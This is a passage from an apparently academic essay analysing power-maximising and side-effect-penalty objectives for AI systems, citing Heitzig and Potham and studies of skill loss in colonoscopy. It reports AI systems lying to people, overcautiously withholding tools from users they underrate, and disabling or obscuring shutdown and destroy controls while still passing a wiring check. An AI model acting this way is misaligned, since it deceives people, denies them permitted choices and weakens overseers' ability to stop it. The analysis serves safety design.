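Each person does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. If both are sure of their expectations and correct, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the AI system convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds 75% of the time. With ζ at 2, Heitzig and Potham's objective in effect favors a low sum of 1/C² over the two people, and the lie lowers that sum from 10 to about 3.6.

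They note that the system would manipulate beliefs only where this increased people's total power, so they are unsure whether the effect is undesirable. To correct for it, they suggest reducing the system's reward by the Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the system predicts. Lying to people about each other would then lower its reward, and the system would have a reason to share its predictions.

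The correction would help, but it covers only beliefs about what other people will do, not beliefs about locks, floors, medicines or the system itself. It compares those beliefs with the system's own prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, the system is rewarded for passing on its mistake. The incentive to share predictions could also lead the system to reveal private plans. Klassen and colleagues give a surprise birthday party as a case where a true belief does harm. Honesty can also prevent cooperation in the example, because a person who correctly expects the other to cooperate has no reason to cooperate. How much of this loss the system accepts depends on the weight of the correction, and Heitzig and Potham neither propose a weight nor test the idea.

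A side-effect penalty gives less reason to lie because it ignores gains, but it still gives some. Suppose the AI system has greased the tiles on cupboard C, and the person's chance of opening it has fallen from 60% to 40% because they now give up sooner. If the system falsely tells them that most people solve the puzzle in ten minutes, they may persist and succeed 60% of the time again. The penalty then disappears if the baseline is taken from the start of the task.

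Penalizing every change in what people believe would be a mistake. Klassen and colleagues point out that keeping someone's beliefs stable may be undesirable when the world is changing. Under such a penalty, a system that had changed the code of cupboard A would do best by letting the person keep trusting the old code. It is better to penalize false beliefs, for instance by listing "knows whether the code has changed" as one of the person's goals. This requires the explicit model of beliefs discussed earlier, which the designer would have to build for the facts that matter most.

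### True information that does harm

Telling the truth can lower effective reachability. If an AI system mentions that cupboard B has 10,000 possible codes, a person who would have tried them all may give up at once, so the remark incurs a small penalty. A patient who hears the real odds of recovery may stop doing their exercises. A system with a strong enough penalty would learn to avoid such remarks.

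In Klassen and colleagues' examples of the open mall and the expired food, however, the person is harmed because they know only part of the truth. Telling them the rest would protect them at least as well as silence, so designers can remove many of these conflicts by giving the system a way to explain itself.

Discouraging truths are a harder case because the harm comes from telling the whole truth. We think a system should answer direct questions truthfully whatever the effect on the penalty, and that the designer should add this as a separate rule. The rule needs exceptions for other people's private information and for knowledge that is dangerous to third parties. Those exceptions can't be derived from a measure of one person's options.

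### Loss of skill

Klassen and colleagues also mention enfeeblement, the concern that people lose know-how as they delegate more to machines. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can point out suspicious spots. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

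A study at four Polish centers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software arrived and the three months after. According to the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the chance of finding one in a patient who had it fell by about a fifth. That chance is higher than 22.4%, because many of the patients counted had no adenoma to find.

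That condition may not hold, because the researchers didn't assign colonoscopies at random to the earlier or later period. The patients, the season or some other trend could have caused the decline. According to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a modest change in patients' ages would matter. The decline remained after adjustment for other factors, with an odds ratio of 0.69 for exposure to AI, but the researchers could adjust only for factors they had recorded. In a media release that Scimex published, they stress the limits of an observational study.

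The cause is also uncertain. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the explanation. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully out of habit. A reminder might fix careless searching within a day, but a lost skill takes practice to recover. The two cases therefore need different person models.

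Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

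| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the result is consistent with a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The software didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

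The seven inexperienced doctors might have been expected to improve over the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. But after adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, their odds ratio was 1.03, which is practically no change. No doctor in the trial went without AI throughout, so we can't tell whether the software kept them from improving. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

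A third piece of evidence is a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill from using AI is therefore plausible but not established, and it probably varies with how much people rely on the tool. A designer can't take a rate of forgetting for a person model from this literature. It is safer to measure every few months how well people manage without the AI system.

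### Planning for the assistant to fail

To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI system assume a chance δ at each step that it breaks down and does nothing from then on. It then has a reason to preserve skills that people don't need while it is working.

How much this matters depends on δ and on the discount factor γ_r that the system applies to future power. For a permanent breakdown, the share of the discounted future that comes after it is

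1 − (1 − γ_r) / (1 − γ_r(1 − δ))

The next table shows this share for several values of δ, with γ_r at 0.99. It also shows how much capability the person loses on average if they forget the code for cupboard A because the system always opens it for them.

| Assumed chance of breakdown per step | Share of the future without the system | Cost of letting the person forget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
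| 0.1% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.49 |
| The system is idle from now on | 100% | 0.98 |

Heitzig and Potham call for a δ above 1 − γ_r (1% here), so at least about half of the weight would fall on life after the breakdown. The side-effect penalty is based on the assumption in the last row, so it is the strictest version of the same idea.

They also propose a harsher assumption, that the system may turn against people and start to minimize their power. A designer can add a "corrupted" flag to the world model and reverse the sign of power whenever the flag is set. A system that only expected to break down would make sure the person could still dial the code. If it also expected to become corrupted, it would have a reason to avoid being the only one able to change the code. They report no experiment for either proposal.

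Preparing for failure takes up people's time. A system that assumed a high δ might make its users dial every code themselves and navigate every journey without help, although many people are glad they no longer need to remember their friends' phone numbers. The designer can address this by asking people which abilities they want to keep and giving the others little weight.

### Withholding and teaching

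A system that underrates people may restrict them for their own good. With a power objective, it has a motive for this even if it has no task to protect anyone, because an accident today reduces what the person can do later. Heitzig and Potham work this out for a pill that puts the person into a permanent coma. While awake, the person can reach the equivalent of x goals with certainty, and having the pill adds a little more, v, for the extra choice. In a coma they can reach only one goal, which is staying alive. With the settings they use, the system provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about

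((1 − γ_r) / γ_r) · v / x²

With γ_r at 0.99 and x at 100, the limit is about v in a million. Few people would object to this for the pill, but the same reasoning applies to useful things that are sometimes dangerous. Suppose a power saw adds ten goals to the hundred, and an accident with it would leave the person as helpless as the coma would. The exact formula gives a limit of about 9 in a million per step, or 0.3% a year if a step is a day. If the system estimates the risk at 1% a year, the person doesn't get the saw, even if the true risk is 0.1%.

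A side-effect penalty doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't reward preventing a future loss. It also doesn't penalize a system for not handing over a saw that the person wouldn't have had anyway. But the task can create the incentive. If a care home tells its AI system to prevent injuries, the system may have an incentive to remove the kitchen knives, and a low estimate of the residents' skill makes the penalty for removing them small.

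The natural reply is that the system could teach people instead of restricting them. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach useful skills and provide information, but they describe this as an intuition and don't prove it. Their model offers some support for it. The rationality parameter β can depend on the situation, so the system gains by creating situations in which people choose more reliably.

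We can work out when teaching wins in the menu example. Someone with a β of 2 faces a menu of 19 choices and has 0.69 bits of power. The system can shorten the menu to six choices, which gives them 1.09 bits immediately, or it can leave the menu alone and run a course that raises their β to 3, which gives them 2.40 bits at the end. If the system simply adds up discounted bits, a course of T steps scores higher when

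γ_r^T > (1.09 − 0.69) / (2.40 − 0.69) ≈ 0.24

With γ_r at 0.99, the course can last up to about 143 steps. At 0.999 it can last ten times as long, so a system with the lower γ_r will restrict some people it would teach if γ_r were higher.

The system must also estimate that the person is likely enough to learn. For a course of 30 steps, it will shorten the menu unless it puts the chance of success above about 32%. A system that underestimates what people can do now will often underestimate how fast they learn, so the reply is weakest in the cases it is meant to cover.

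Teaching also competes with other uses of the system's time. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay the next box. It ends up with more switches than the person, although it never aimed to.

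The robot in the example can't talk. But suppose it could relabel a switch in one step, and that opening a box and handing over a switch also take one step each. If every box contains four readable switches, the robot can open a new box and hand over all four in five steps, while relabeling and handing over four old ones takes eight. The robot would keep opening boxes and start relabeling only when the boxes ran out.

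Under a side-effect penalty, an AI system gains from teaching someone only when the teaching reverses a loss the system caused. If the system has replaced someone's oven controls, teaching them the new ones brings their reachability back up to the baseline. This lowers the penalty if the baseline runs from the start of the task. With the stepwise baseline, the system has already been penalized for the loss and gains nothing by reversing it.

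### Shutdown controls that nobody can use

Suppose an AI system has a shutdown control that requires a four-digit code, and nobody knows the code. Physical reachability for the goal "the system is off" is 0.99, so by a physical measure people are in control. Effective reachability is 0.0099, which is closer to the truth. But under the effective measure, the system's penalty for removing the control would also be only 0.0099, as with cupboard B. Even under the mixed rule, which puts a tenth of the weight on physical reachability, the penalty is only 0.108.

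Here the designer shouldn't rely on a penalty that the system can trade off against its task. The designer should instead forbid the system to alter the control and separately require that people can use it. Drills can test the second requirement: the designer picks people at random from those on duty, asks them to stop the system and records how many manage it in time. It takes 59 successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the people on duty can stop the system in time.

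The usual calculation of effective reachability needs two changes when the goal is to keep a person able to switch the AI system off. First, the calculation assumes the system stays idle while the person acts, and an idle system doesn't resist being switched off, so the designer has to simulate what the system would really do. Second, the discount factor should be lower, because delay matters more in an emergency. With γ at 0.9999, a person who needs 300 steps to find the manual still scores 0.97, which is reasonable for opening a cupboard but far too high for using an emergency stop.

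Heitzig and Potham examine whether a system that maximizes human power would leave such controls alone. Their robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It expects that a person who has working buttons will keep it paused a fraction p of the time and destroy it with probability q at each step. They find that for most settings it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently.

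The result depends heavily on how much the person needs the robot. In the paper's numerical example, the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ_r is 0.99. The robot then enables the pause button if p is below about 1/11. The table applies the same formula to people who can do less on their own.

| Power without the robot, if it is 100 with it | The robot allows pausing if p is below |
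|---|---|
| 90 | 9% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Loss of skill therefore makes a robot of this kind harder to stop. As people come to depend on it, they lose more when it is paused, so the robot allows fewer pauses. The limit on the destroy button is stricter. Even in the first row, the robot enables that button only if q is below about 0.1%.

The exact limits shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on how much a working button counts. The 2026 version says that the pause button adds one bit of power, but its formula adds 1 to what is effectively a number of goals. If we count a full bit throughout and otherwise keep the same settings, the robot allows pausing when

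p < 1 / (γ_r · (2^d − 1))

where d is the number of bits that its help adds. Help worth one bit or less never leads it to disable the button. With help worth three bits the limit is 14%, and with ten bits it is 0.1%. The general pattern survives, but a designer could get almost any answer by changing how the goals are counted.

Heitzig and Potham's model also assumes that a person can use any button that is enabled. If the robot could leave the destroy button connected without explaining it, the person's capability for "the robot is destroyed" would be close to zero. The score would then be about the same as with the button disabled, although a check of the wiring alone would find nothing wrong.

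The side-effect penalty avoids part of this problem. It doesn't count the AI system's help as part of what people can do, so pausing the system doesn't count as a loss to them, and hiding the instructions counts like any other loss. The task can still give the system a reason to avoid being paused, since it earns no reward while paused.
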